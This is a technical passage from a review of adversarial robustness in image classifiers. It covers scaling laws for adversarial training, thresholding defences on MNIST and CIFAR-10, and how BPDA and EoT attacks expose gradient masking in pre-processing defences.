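The first term is the loss from the network being too small. It shrinks slowly as $N$ grows, because the exponent $\alpha$ is only 0.24 (the constant $A$ is 6.69). The second is the loss from having too few images, and it shrinks about as slowly, because $\beta$ is 0.23 ($B$ is 9.89). The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. With perfect images, the floor is $E$, or 0.48. Worse images raise it, because $\eta$ is positive (0.16). They also shrink the second term, because $\zeta$ is negative (−0.28), so adding more of them lowers the loss by less.

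A second fit estimates robust accuracy from the loss $L$ as roughly $1.26 - 0.75L$. The next table applies both fits to the largest network in the study, trained on 100 million images of the best quality. The accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and are about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack would give.

| Setting | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 316 million parameters, 100 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.73 | 71% |
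| Ten times the parameters | 0.70 | 73% |
| Ten times the images | 0.69 | 74% |
| Perfect images (FID 0) | 0.68 | 74% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

These numbers let us roughly estimate how much extra training data would match a pre-processor's gain in robust accuracy, though the amount depends heavily on the model. For a model this large, matching a three-point gain takes nearly ten times as many images, or about 900 million more. For Wang and colleagues' network trained without generated images, it took fewer than 100,000 more.

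The study also examined how best to use a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, and according to the fit, $N$ and $D$ should increase at about the same rate. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' 70.69% model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training run. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters and reached 71.59%. The smaller network requires more data, since it can process about 340 million images with that computation, compared with 100 million for the larger one.

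The model that reached 73.71% has 366 million parameters and used more computation. Another model, trained on 300 million generated images and no CIFAR-10 photographs, still reached 71.7%.

### The predicted ceiling

This fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, several hundred million times the computation used for the 73.71% model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. According to the formula, a model trained with that much computation should have trillions of parameters and use tens of trillions of images.

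The exact ceiling is very uncertain. It is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, and a second formula, in which poor image quality limits the benefit of more data, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling at 87% with the same conversion. The fit also leaves out small networks trained on very large sets, which did worse than it predicts. The evidence comes from one dataset, one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a different ceiling. The finding that accuracy grows slowly with scale is much better supported, because the formula also predicted the loss for two sets of images left out of the fit.

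### Images that no longer match their labels

The plateau might come from the choice of formula, or some attacked images might no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 each classified the attacked versions and marked their confidence as low or high. The three team members also classified the originals.

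The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

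If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement suggests the prediction is right, but three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the original photographs, so some of their errors come from tiny, unclear pictures rather than the attack. The 90.46% figure also applies only to attacks on one network. Earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may change as models improve.

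Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a limit of 8/255 always preserves the label. Training attacks can also make a label inaccurate. In one example, the ten-step training attack turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label stayed "horse". Dong and colleagues proposed this kind of label noise as a cause of robust overfitting, and extra images do not remove it.

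### Using fewer of the images

Each of the millions of generated images adds so little that most may be unnecessary. Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* by ranking images and dropping the least useful. Their score measures how much the model's probability for the correct class fluctuates during adversarial training. Computing it for every image would mean training on the whole set, so they scored a smaller sample and gave each remaining image the average score of its nearest neighbours.

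From two million EDM images, they kept one million. Robust accuracy was 63.56% when they ranked images within each class, 62.29% when they ranked them all together and 63.13% when they chose at random. The best ranking was 0.43 points better than random selection. That gain exceeds the 0.12-point variation Wang and colleagues found when repeating such a run, but it is small for the extra work. The number of training steps stayed the same, so pruning reduced the number of images but not the computation in the final run.

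Removing real photographs lowers robust accuracy much more than removing generated images. In training without generated images, dropping a quarter of CIFAR-10, chosen by the best score, lowered robust accuracy from 54.19% to 52.58%. Dropping half by the same score lowered it to 41.04%, while dropping a random half lowered it only to 44.93%, so the score does not reliably identify which photographs matter.

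### The current record and larger images

In July 2026, the top model on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard was MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, with 75.28% robust accuracy. According to Bunzel, it uses WideResNet-94-16, the same architecture as the 73.71% model. The leaderboard's 98 entries average 53.44% robust accuracy, which is lower than large networks reached without generated images.

A 2026 result suggests that a classifier can learn more from a generator than it does from the generated images alone. Huang and colleagues train the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model, which they found were already partly robust. Their model reached 72.03%, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' model, which used the same number of generated images and epochs.

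There is less evidence for larger photographs, and it is less encouraging. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy only from 44.44% to 45.30% with generated images. The gain may be small because ImageNet already has more than a million real training images, or because the generator was not good enough. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69%.

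The broadest recent scaling study, Zimmerli's *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), provides little evidence about adversarial training itself. It tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style. None of these tests searches for the worst perturbation using the model's gradients. Ten times more data was associated with a 3.2% lower attack success rate on average, and ten times more parameters with a 13.4% lower one. By contrast, in the scaling law fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues, more images help at least as much as more parameters. They propose testing the law next on ImageNet and other architectures.

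## When a fixed transformation provably replaces data: thresholding

Adding training images is expensive and raises robust accuracy slowly. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. They also described a problem in which thresholding, a fixed transformation that rounds each input value to one of two levels, completely removes the need for extra examples.

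### The Bernoulli model

In the Bernoulli model, an "image" is a list of $d$ numbers, each either +1 or −1. A hidden pattern $\theta$ of +1s and −1s represents one class, and the opposite pattern $-\theta$ represents the other. An image with label $y$ is a noisy copy of its class pattern:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12+\tau,\\ -y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12-\tau.\end{cases}$$

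The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly each number depends on the label. At $\tau = 0$ the image is pure noise, and at $\tau = \tfrac12$ it is a perfect copy. Schmidt and colleagues based the model on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The attacker can change every number by up to $\epsilon$, and the results don't have to be +1 or −1.

One training example is again enough for clean accuracy. If $\tau \ge c\,d^{-1/4}$ for a constant $c$, then with high probability the linear classifier whose weights are the example multiplied by its label has a clean error of at most 1%.

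For linear classifiers, robust accuracy takes many more examples. With $\tau = c\,d^{-1/4}$ and $\epsilon$ below $3\tau$, every method of learning a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12-\gamma$ when

$$n \le c'\,\frac{\epsilon^2\gamma^2 d}{\log(d/\gamma)},$$

for any $\gamma$ between 0 and ½. When $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\tau$, the right-hand side grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, as in the Gaussian model. Above $3\tau$, no amount of data is enough, because every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth. The full proof in the preprint by Schmidt and colleagues gives explicit constants, and with those the bound is below one example for any realistic image size. As in the Gaussian case, the theorem describes how the requirement grows and doesn't estimate it.

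Suppose $d$ = 10,000 and $\tau$ = 0.125, so each number matches its class pattern 62.5% of the time. With weights from one example, the correct class gets an average score of 625 on a new image, with a standard deviation of 97, so errors on unperturbed images are extremely rare. But an attacker with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 can lower the score by 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, which causes the classifier to mislabel nearly every image. With $\theta$ itself as the weights, the average score would be 2,500, so the classifier would withstand this attack but not one with $\epsilon$ above 0.25.

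### How thresholding undoes the attack

Now let $T$ round every number before the classifier receives the image. Negative numbers become −1, and all others, including zero, become +1.

For any $\epsilon$ below 1, the attacker can't push a +1 below zero or a −1 up to zero. Rounding therefore restores the original image exactly, and the classifier's robust error equals its clean error. One example is again enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

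Here are five numbers from such a problem, with $\epsilon$ = 0.5. The weights come from one training example of the +1 class, and the new image also belongs to that class.

| Number | Weight | New image | After the attack | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
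| **Score** | | **+1** | **−1.5** | **+1** |

The score is the sum of each weight times the corresponding value. The attack moves every value by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, which changes the predicted class. Rounding reverses all five changes, but it does not remove the noise in the third and fourth values, where the training example and the new image disagree.

Rounding also removes the useful gradients from an attack, which can make a weak defence look strong. This is not a concern here because the proof covers every permitted perturbation, however the attacker finds it.

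### Thresholding on MNIST

About 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) and 8% are close to 1 (white), according to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019). This is partly due to how the dataset was made. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the digits had already been binarised, and later resizing probably added the greys.

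To test thresholding on MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with two fixed channels. The first computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon)$ for each pixel $x$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-(1-\epsilon))$ in the preprint and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-\epsilon)$ in the published paper. The table compares these formulas for $\epsilon$ = 0.3 and an attack of the same size.

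| Pixel | Pixel value | First channel | Second channel (preprint) | Second channel (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 → 0.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.7 → 0.4 |
| White | 1 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Both versions round less completely than the theorem assumes. The preprint's channels remove any change to a black pixel but not to a white one. In the published version, one channel removes each change and the other passes it on.

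Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks with and without these channels on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using ordinary and adversarial training. They set $\epsilon$ in the channels to 0.1 for ordinary training and to the training attack's perturbation limit for adversarial training. The networks with the channels needed significantly fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. The paper plots these results but doesn't quantify the reduction. Even with ordinary training, the channels gave nearly the best robust accuracy then known for a perturbation limit of 0.1.

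This is direct evidence of a lower data requirement, because the experiment varied the size of the training set. The fixed layer gave the original network no new abilities, because the network could have learned these filters. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarially trained MNIST networks do learn them. Two such networks used only 3 of their 32 first-layer filters, and each of these had a single non-zero weight, so it thresholded one pixel. Building in the thresholds probably saves the examples that a network would otherwise need to learn them.

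*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, by Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), supports the idea that MNIST is easy because it is nearly binary. They made versions of MNIST with softer edges and more grey pixels, then trained and tested new networks on each. At a perturbation limit of 0.3, robust accuracy was 98.1% on fully binarised digits, 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the most heavily smoothed ones. With ordinary training, clean accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.3% on all versions.

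Both studies measured robust accuracy with PGD, which may overestimate the robustness of networks with thresholds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that an MNIST network with learned threshold filters resisted gradient-based attacks but did poorly against attacks that use only the model's decisions.

A certificate avoids this problem. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rounded each MNIST pixel to one of two values before passing the image to an adversarially trained network. For each test image, they listed every rounded version an attacker could produce and checked the network's answer on all of them. At a limit of 0.1, the network was right on every version for 96.43% of test images, so no attack within the limit can succeed on those images. At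 0.3, most images had too many versions to check, and the certified share fell to 4.31%. Accuracy under attack at that limit was 97.24%, compared with 92.72% without rounding.

Thresholding works so well as a defence on MNIST that high robust accuracy there is little evidence of a method's general value. Schott, Rauber and colleagues found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) that the leading defence of the time did not do much better than binarising the input.

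### Why it fails on CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues also tried threshold filters on CIFAR-10 and saw no significant difference from the standard network. Colour values in photographs cover the whole range, so many of them are close to any threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack of 8/255, or about 0.03, can raise a value of 0.49 to 0.52. The filter then outputs 1 instead of 0, a change about 32 times larger than the attacker's.

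If colour values were spread evenly, about 6% of them, or about 190 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, would be within 8/255 of the threshold. The attacker could choose which of these to flip.

Rounding to more levels makes each jump smaller but adds more boundaries. With eight levels, each jump is 1/7 of the range, and the attacker could push about 44% of evenly spread values across a boundary. With 32 levels, each jump is about the size of the attack, so the attacker can move every value to a neighbouring level and rounding removes almost none of the attack.

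Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and trained it further on rounded images. They adapted their attack to the rounding by using a smooth substitute for its gradient.

| Levels per colour | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| 32 | 87.60% | 47.13% |
| 8 | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| 2 | 78.35% | 38.32% |

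Using two levels made the network worse on both measures. The gains of under two points with 8 and 32 levels are weak evidence of a benefit, because those networks had extra training and faced an attack with approximate gradients. Choosing the colours to suit the dataset did no better than spacing the levels evenly.

The result depends heavily on whether the attacker acts before or after the rounding. Ding and colleagues rounded all the CIFAR-10 images to two levels first, then trained and attacked a network on the rounded images. Its robust accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 43.2% for a network trained and tested on the original photographs. Every value was already 0 or 1 when the attack began, so none was near the threshold. A pre-processor lacks this protection because the attacker changes the photograph before it is rounded, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

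On the rounded photographs, robust accuracy was almost equal to clean accuracy (80.0%), as expected from the Bernoulli theorem. As Ding and colleagues added training images, robust test accuracy kept rising on CIFAR-10 but levelled off at about 27,000 images on MNIST. They found this difference between two binary datasets interesting. A likely reason is that thresholding can reduce the data needed for robust accuracy only to the amount needed for clean accuracy, and recognising animals and vehicles takes many examples even without an attacker. Rounding also discards information. With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original photographs to 80.3% on the rounded ones.

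### The condition for saving data

A transformation that saves data has to do two things. It must give the same output for an image and for all its permitted perturbations, and it must keep the classes different enough for a classifier to learn them from few examples. For any classifier $f$ applied after a transformation $T$,

$$\text{robust error of } f(T(x)) \;\le\; \text{clean error of } f(T(x)) \;+\; P\big(\text{some permitted } \delta \text{ changes } T(x)\big).$$

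This holds because an attack that doesn't change $T(x)$ can't change the classifier's output. In the Bernoulli model with $\epsilon$ below 1, the last term is zero. For CIFAR-10 photographs rounded to two levels, it is probably close to one, since almost any photograph has at least one value near the threshold.

When the last term is large, the classifier must be robust to the changes that survive thresholding. Chen and colleagues found that the attacker could flip about 47 of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST image. With rounding, their ordinary MNIST network reached 75.35% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.3, compared with 97.24% for the adversarially trained one. Thresholding removed most of the attack, but adversarial training still helped against the rest.

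For rounding, the condition comes down to distances. Suppose the levels are at least $\Gamma$ apart and every pixel starts within $r$ of its own level. An attack then changes nothing if

$$r + \epsilon < \Gamma/2.$$

In the Bernoulli model, $\Gamma$ = 2 and $r$ = 0, which gives the limit of 1. Chen and colleagues proved a related result for images whose pixel values form well-separated clusters, using levels estimated from the training data. In photographs, the levels can't be both far apart and close to every pixel value. A few widely spaced levels lose too much detail, and many levels are too close together to stop the attack.

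Even on MNIST, thresholding can remove the differences people use to tell digits apart. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a thresholded model that resists changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. The paper gives pairs of images that people label differently but that become identical after thresholding, so the model has to give both the same label.

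The condition also depends on the type of attack. Thresholding removes small changes to every pixel, but if an attacker can turn a few pixels from black to white, thresholding does not remove those changes.

### What a pre-processor has to know

As explained earlier, no fixed pre-processor can reduce the data requirement below the Gaussian lower bound. In the worked example for the Gaussian model, with one training image, rounding every value to +1 or −1 raises the clean error from 0.004% to about 0.5% and leaves the robust error above 99.99%. The original values were not limited to +1 and −1, so rounding cannot restore them, and it discards useful information without removing the attack.

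Together, the two models suggest that a pre-processor can save data only by adding correct knowledge of the data's structure that the learner would otherwise have to get from examples or would fail to use. This is an inference from the theorems, neither of which states it. In the Bernoulli model, this knowledge is that every clean value is +1 or −1. The threshold contains no information about $\theta$, so the classifier still has to learn what the classes look like.

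The Bernoulli lower bound applies only to linear classifiers, so a more flexible learner might not need a fixed threshold. On MNIST, however, adding one to a convolutional network still reduced the number of images it needed. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that more prior information could help in learning robust classifiers, and that defences may have to be tailored to each dataset. For photographs, knowledge about single pixel values isn't enough, so a useful pre-processor would need to rely on the relationships between pixels, as filters and denoisers do.

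## How pre-processing can look more robust than it is

Thresholding binary images can be proved robust to every permitted perturbation. Filters, compressors and denoisers for photographs usually have no such proof, so researchers measure their robustness by attacking them, and a weak attack makes them look more robust than they are. Even a small overestimate matters when the claim is that pre-processing reduces the need for data, because a large model may need hundreds of millions more images to gain three percentage points of robust accuracy.

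### Attacking the classifier or the whole system

An attacker who doesn't know about the pre-processor $T$ searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $L(f(x+\delta), y)$. In the defended system, $f$ classifies $T(x+\delta)$ instead, so this attack only tests whether $T$ disrupts a perturbation made for a different system. An attacker who knows about $T$ maximises $L(f(T(x+\delta)), y)$, the loss of the defended system.

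Attacks that ignore the pre-processing and attacks that account for it can give very different results. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested JPEG compression in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Accuracy was about 70% without an attack and 65.68% when the attack ignored the compression. It fell to 0.26% after 400 steps of PGD through a smooth version of JPEG.

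The names for these attackers vary. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but does not know about the defence, while Räber and colleagues call the same attacker "black-box". A robust accuracy labelled with either term may not measure robustness to an attack on the whole system.

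### How a pre-processor hides gradients

An attacker who knows about the pre-processor can still fail if the attack can't get a useful gradient through it. This problem is called gradient masking, and pre-processors cause it in several ways.

Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. PGD then doesn't move the pixel. JPEG has the same problem because it rounds the numbers that describe each block of the image. Random noise leaves a gradient, but the gradient computed for one noise draw may point the wrong way for the next. Long chains of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode.

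None of this removes the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed or adapted attacks for each case, including BPDA and EoT, the two now in general use.

### BPDA on a rounding step

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real pre-processor when computing the classifier's output, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which treats the pre-processor as if it did nothing:

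$$\nabla_x f(T(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=T(x)}.$$

This is reasonable when $T(x)$ is close to $x$. A denoiser should change an image only mildly, since the attack itself is small (Chan, 2020, *Lecture 36 Defending Attacks*).

Suppose a pre-processor rounds three pixel values to the nearest multiple of 20, giving $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The classifier computes the score $r_1 - r_2 + r_3 - 150$ and is correct when the score is positive. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 levels, in steps of 4.

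1. The forward pass rounds the pixels and gives a score of 30.
2. The true gradient is zero for all three pixels, so ordinary PGD stops here.
3. BPDA takes the gradient with respect to the rounded values, (+1, −1, +1), and applies it to the original pixels.
4. To lower the score, the attack reduces the first and third pixels by 4 and raises the second by 4. It then repeats the process from the new image.

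| | Pixels | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 117, 87, 140 | 120, 80, 140 | 30 |
| After one step | 113, 91, 136 | 120, 100, 140 | 10 |
| After two steps | 109, 95, 132 | 100, 100, 140 | −10 |

After two steps, the classifier is wrong. Rounding removed the change to the third pixel, which never crossed a rounding boundary, but the changes to the other two were enough. The first pixel had to move twice before its rounded value changed. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

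The substitute belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was optimising against a different system from the one being attacked.

### EoT on a noisy input

Expectation over transformation (EoT) attacks the average behaviour of a randomised defence. The attacker doesn't know which noise the system will draw but does know its distribution, and can estimate the average gradient from $k$ draws:

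$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

Here are made-up gradients for two pixels under five noise draws:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | +3 | −1 | +2 | +4 | −2 | +1.2 |
| Pixel B | −2 | +1 | −4 | −1 | +3 | −0.6 |

Based on the average, the attacker should raise pixel A and lower pixel B. An attack that used only the second or fifth draw would move both pixels the wrong way.

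The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 0.3 across draws, with roughly Gaussian variation and a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the wrong sign 38% of the time, an average of ten draws 17%, and an average of 100 draws about 0.1%. Even a single draw is right more often than wrong, so an attack that uses too few draws can partly compensate by taking more steps, but one that also takes few steps cannot.

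If a pre-processor is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine the methods by averaging BPDA gradients over several draws.

### Why standard AutoAttack can overstate a randomised defence

AutoAttack's standard version relies on the same image always producing the same output. Its PGD attacks use one gradient per step and return to the best point found so far when the loss stops improving. With a randomised defence, that point may look best only because of the noise drawn when it was evaluated. Square Attack keeps a random change only if it seems to help, and noise makes that comparison unreliable too.

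A version of AutoAttack with EoT averages over several draws. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), one network with a noisy pre-processor scored 67.24% under standard AutoAttack but 62.36% under the EoT version. It scored 58.28% without the pre-processor, so EoT more than halved the apparent gain.

### The 2018 re-evaluation

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG compression and rounding pixel values to eight levels. They considered total variance minimisation and image quilting the strongest. The first keeps a random set of pixels and reconstructs a smooth image from them, and the second rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. Their best defences stopped 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. They argued that a good transformation should be random and non-differentiable because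 this makes it hard to attack.

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman et al. (2018) replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack then known, compared with a previous best of 50.00%.

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) pre-processes images with a generative model trained on the same images as the classifier. It replaces each colour value in turn with the most probable value within a small range. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 sequential steps, which makes gradients through the whole process very hard to use. Song and colleagues reported that the method raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tested from 32% to 70%, and that it worked especially well with adversarial training.

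Athalye and colleagues re-tested each of these defences under the conditions stated in its original paper. The CIFAR-10 figures below use a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Dataset | Earlier accuracy under attack | Accuracy under BPDA or EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
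| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

In the same study, adversarial training without a pre-processor kept 47% accuracy, so thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training attack, which was designed for the encoded inputs and was too weak to prepare the model for BPDA. Gradient masking can therefore do harm during training as well as testing. The model learns from perturbations that are far from the worst case, so a pre-processor of this kind would waste training data.

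PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier. There is no comparable figure for the input transformations. Athalye and colleagues list them among the defences proposed for use with adversarial training, but Guo and colleagues left it to future work to combine the transformations with the form of adversarial training they preferred.

The study covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

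One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its creators tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and said an attack over many more patterns was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EoT to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

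### Compression defences that are harder to attack

More recent compressors are neural networks that learn to encode an image and reconstruct it. Räber and colleagues tested several in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Some are trained for accurate reconstruction, while others are also trained for *realism*, which means their outputs should look like natural photographs even if the fine details are invented. One of the models, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting.

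The table gives accuracy at a limit of 4/255. The learned substitute is a form of BPDA in which a second network, trained to imitate the compressor, supplies the gradients.

| Compressor | No attack | Attack ignores compressor | Gradients through compressor, 10 steps | Learned substitute, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
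| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior, a compressor trained without realism, is a clear case of gradient masking. Its gradients are available but useless to an attacker, since replacing them with random noise made almost no difference to the attack. The attack that ignored the compressor did far better, and the one that used the learned substitute broke the defence. For CRDR, the compressor's own gradients gave a stronger attack than the substitute did. No single attack was the strongest against all four compressors.

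Repeating a compression step can also mask gradients. With 50 rounds of JPEG and a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was 67.92% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when it used the gradient of a single round. The lower figure is close to the 5.50% accuracy of a defence with only one round.

High-realism CRDR was the most robust, but ten attack steps were too few to measure its robustness. On a subset of 5,000 images, its accuracy fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. Low-realism CRDR fell to 7.68%. Part of the difference comes from low-realism CRDR's lower clean accuracy, but the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (31%, compared with 17%).

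Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives genuine robustness rather than masking gradients. The evidence supports some real benefit, but they find signs of masking in CRDR. At a limit of 16/255, for example, attacks using the learned substitute reduced high-realism accuracy to 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for attacks using the compressor's own gradients. A better attack might reduce the remaining 19% further.

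The benefit did not carry over to adversarially trained models. Räber and colleagues added CRDR to 11 leading robust ImageNet classifiers, and every one lost 3.9 to 6.0 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. These classifiers had not been trained on compressed images, which may explain some of the loss. But if the attack used the study's default of ten steps, it probably overstated the robustness of the compressed versions, and the true loss would be larger.

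### Where the identity substitute fails

BPDA can be a weak attack when it uses the identity to approximate a pre-processor and the approximation is poor. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared how different pre-processors change a clean image. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG left it nearly unchanged, so the identity approximates them fairly well. Diffusion models, which add noise and then remove it step by step, made larger changes that followed the structure of the image.

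Attacks using identity gradients (BPDA) and EoT, with perturbations limited to 4/255, succeeded on 77.6% of images against a mean filter, 81.8% against a Gaussian filter and 54.2% against JPEG, but on only 15.8% against the diffusion defence DiffPure. Computing gradients through a small diffusion model instead raised the success rate against DiffPure to 63.6%. DiffPure had therefore looked robust to BPDA mostly because the attack was weak.

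These numbers are indirect evidence about the identity substitute, because Wang and colleagues made all the adversarial examples using the small diffusion model and then transferred them to the other defences, rather than running BPDA on each filter separately. The results also do not divide cleanly between filters and diffusion models, since the same identity attack succeeded 64.0% of the time against another diffusion defence, SSNI.

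### Checks for a claim of saved data

A claim that a pre-processor replaces training data should pass several checks, most of which follow from Athalye and colleagues' advice on testing defences:

- **Attack the whole system in more than one way.** The tests should include the pre-processor's own gradients where they exist, BPDA with a substitute that resembles the pre-processor, and an attack made for the classifier alone. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them.
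- **Use enough steps and draws.** Both should increase until accuracy stops falling. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, going from one draw to five raised attack success against DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6%, and ten draws raised it to 67.4%. For a randomised defence, the result should also state how many draws decide whether an image counts as misclassified.
- **Look for signs of masking.** Something is wrong if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, or if random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. Accuracy should also fall as the perturbation limit grows, and reach zero when there is no limit. Thermometer encoding failed one of these tests in its original paper, where examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack only to 80%.
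- **Train a baseline on the same data.** The model without the pre-processor needs the same real and synthetic images, the same number of presentations, the same architecture and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. It should also face an equally thorough attack. Comparing with an ordinary classifier would have hidden the harm that thermometer encoding did to adversarial training.
- **Count the data behind the pre-processor.** Image quilting, for instance, drew on a database of a million patches from ImageNet's training set. A generative model or learned compressor may have trained on images that the baseline never received, in which case the pre-processor has moved the data requirement instead of reducing it.

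## Noise and bilateral filtering combined with adversarial training

In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues made the most direct recent claim that a pre-processor can save training data. They put random noise and a simple smoothing filter in front of an adversarially trained network, which reached 74.32% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack. An earlier model that reached 73.71% had trained on 300 million synthetic images. Stalder and colleagues report using about 15% of the data, half the parameters and a third of the epochs of leading defences.

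### The pre-processor

The pre-processor first adds Gaussian noise to every colour value, with mean zero and variance 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation is about 46 on a scale from 0 to 255, nearly six times the attacker's limit of 8. A bilateral filter then smooths the noisy image many times. The network receives filtered images in training and at test time.

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of the pixels $q$ in a small window $\Omega$ around it:

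$$I'(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q\in\Omega} I(q)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|I(p)-I(q)|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\Big).$$

$I(q)$ is the colour of pixel $q$, and $W_p$ is the sum of the weights. The first exponential gives less weight to distant pixels, and the second gives less weight to pixels of a different colour. The filter therefore smooths within a surface but leaves edges sharp.

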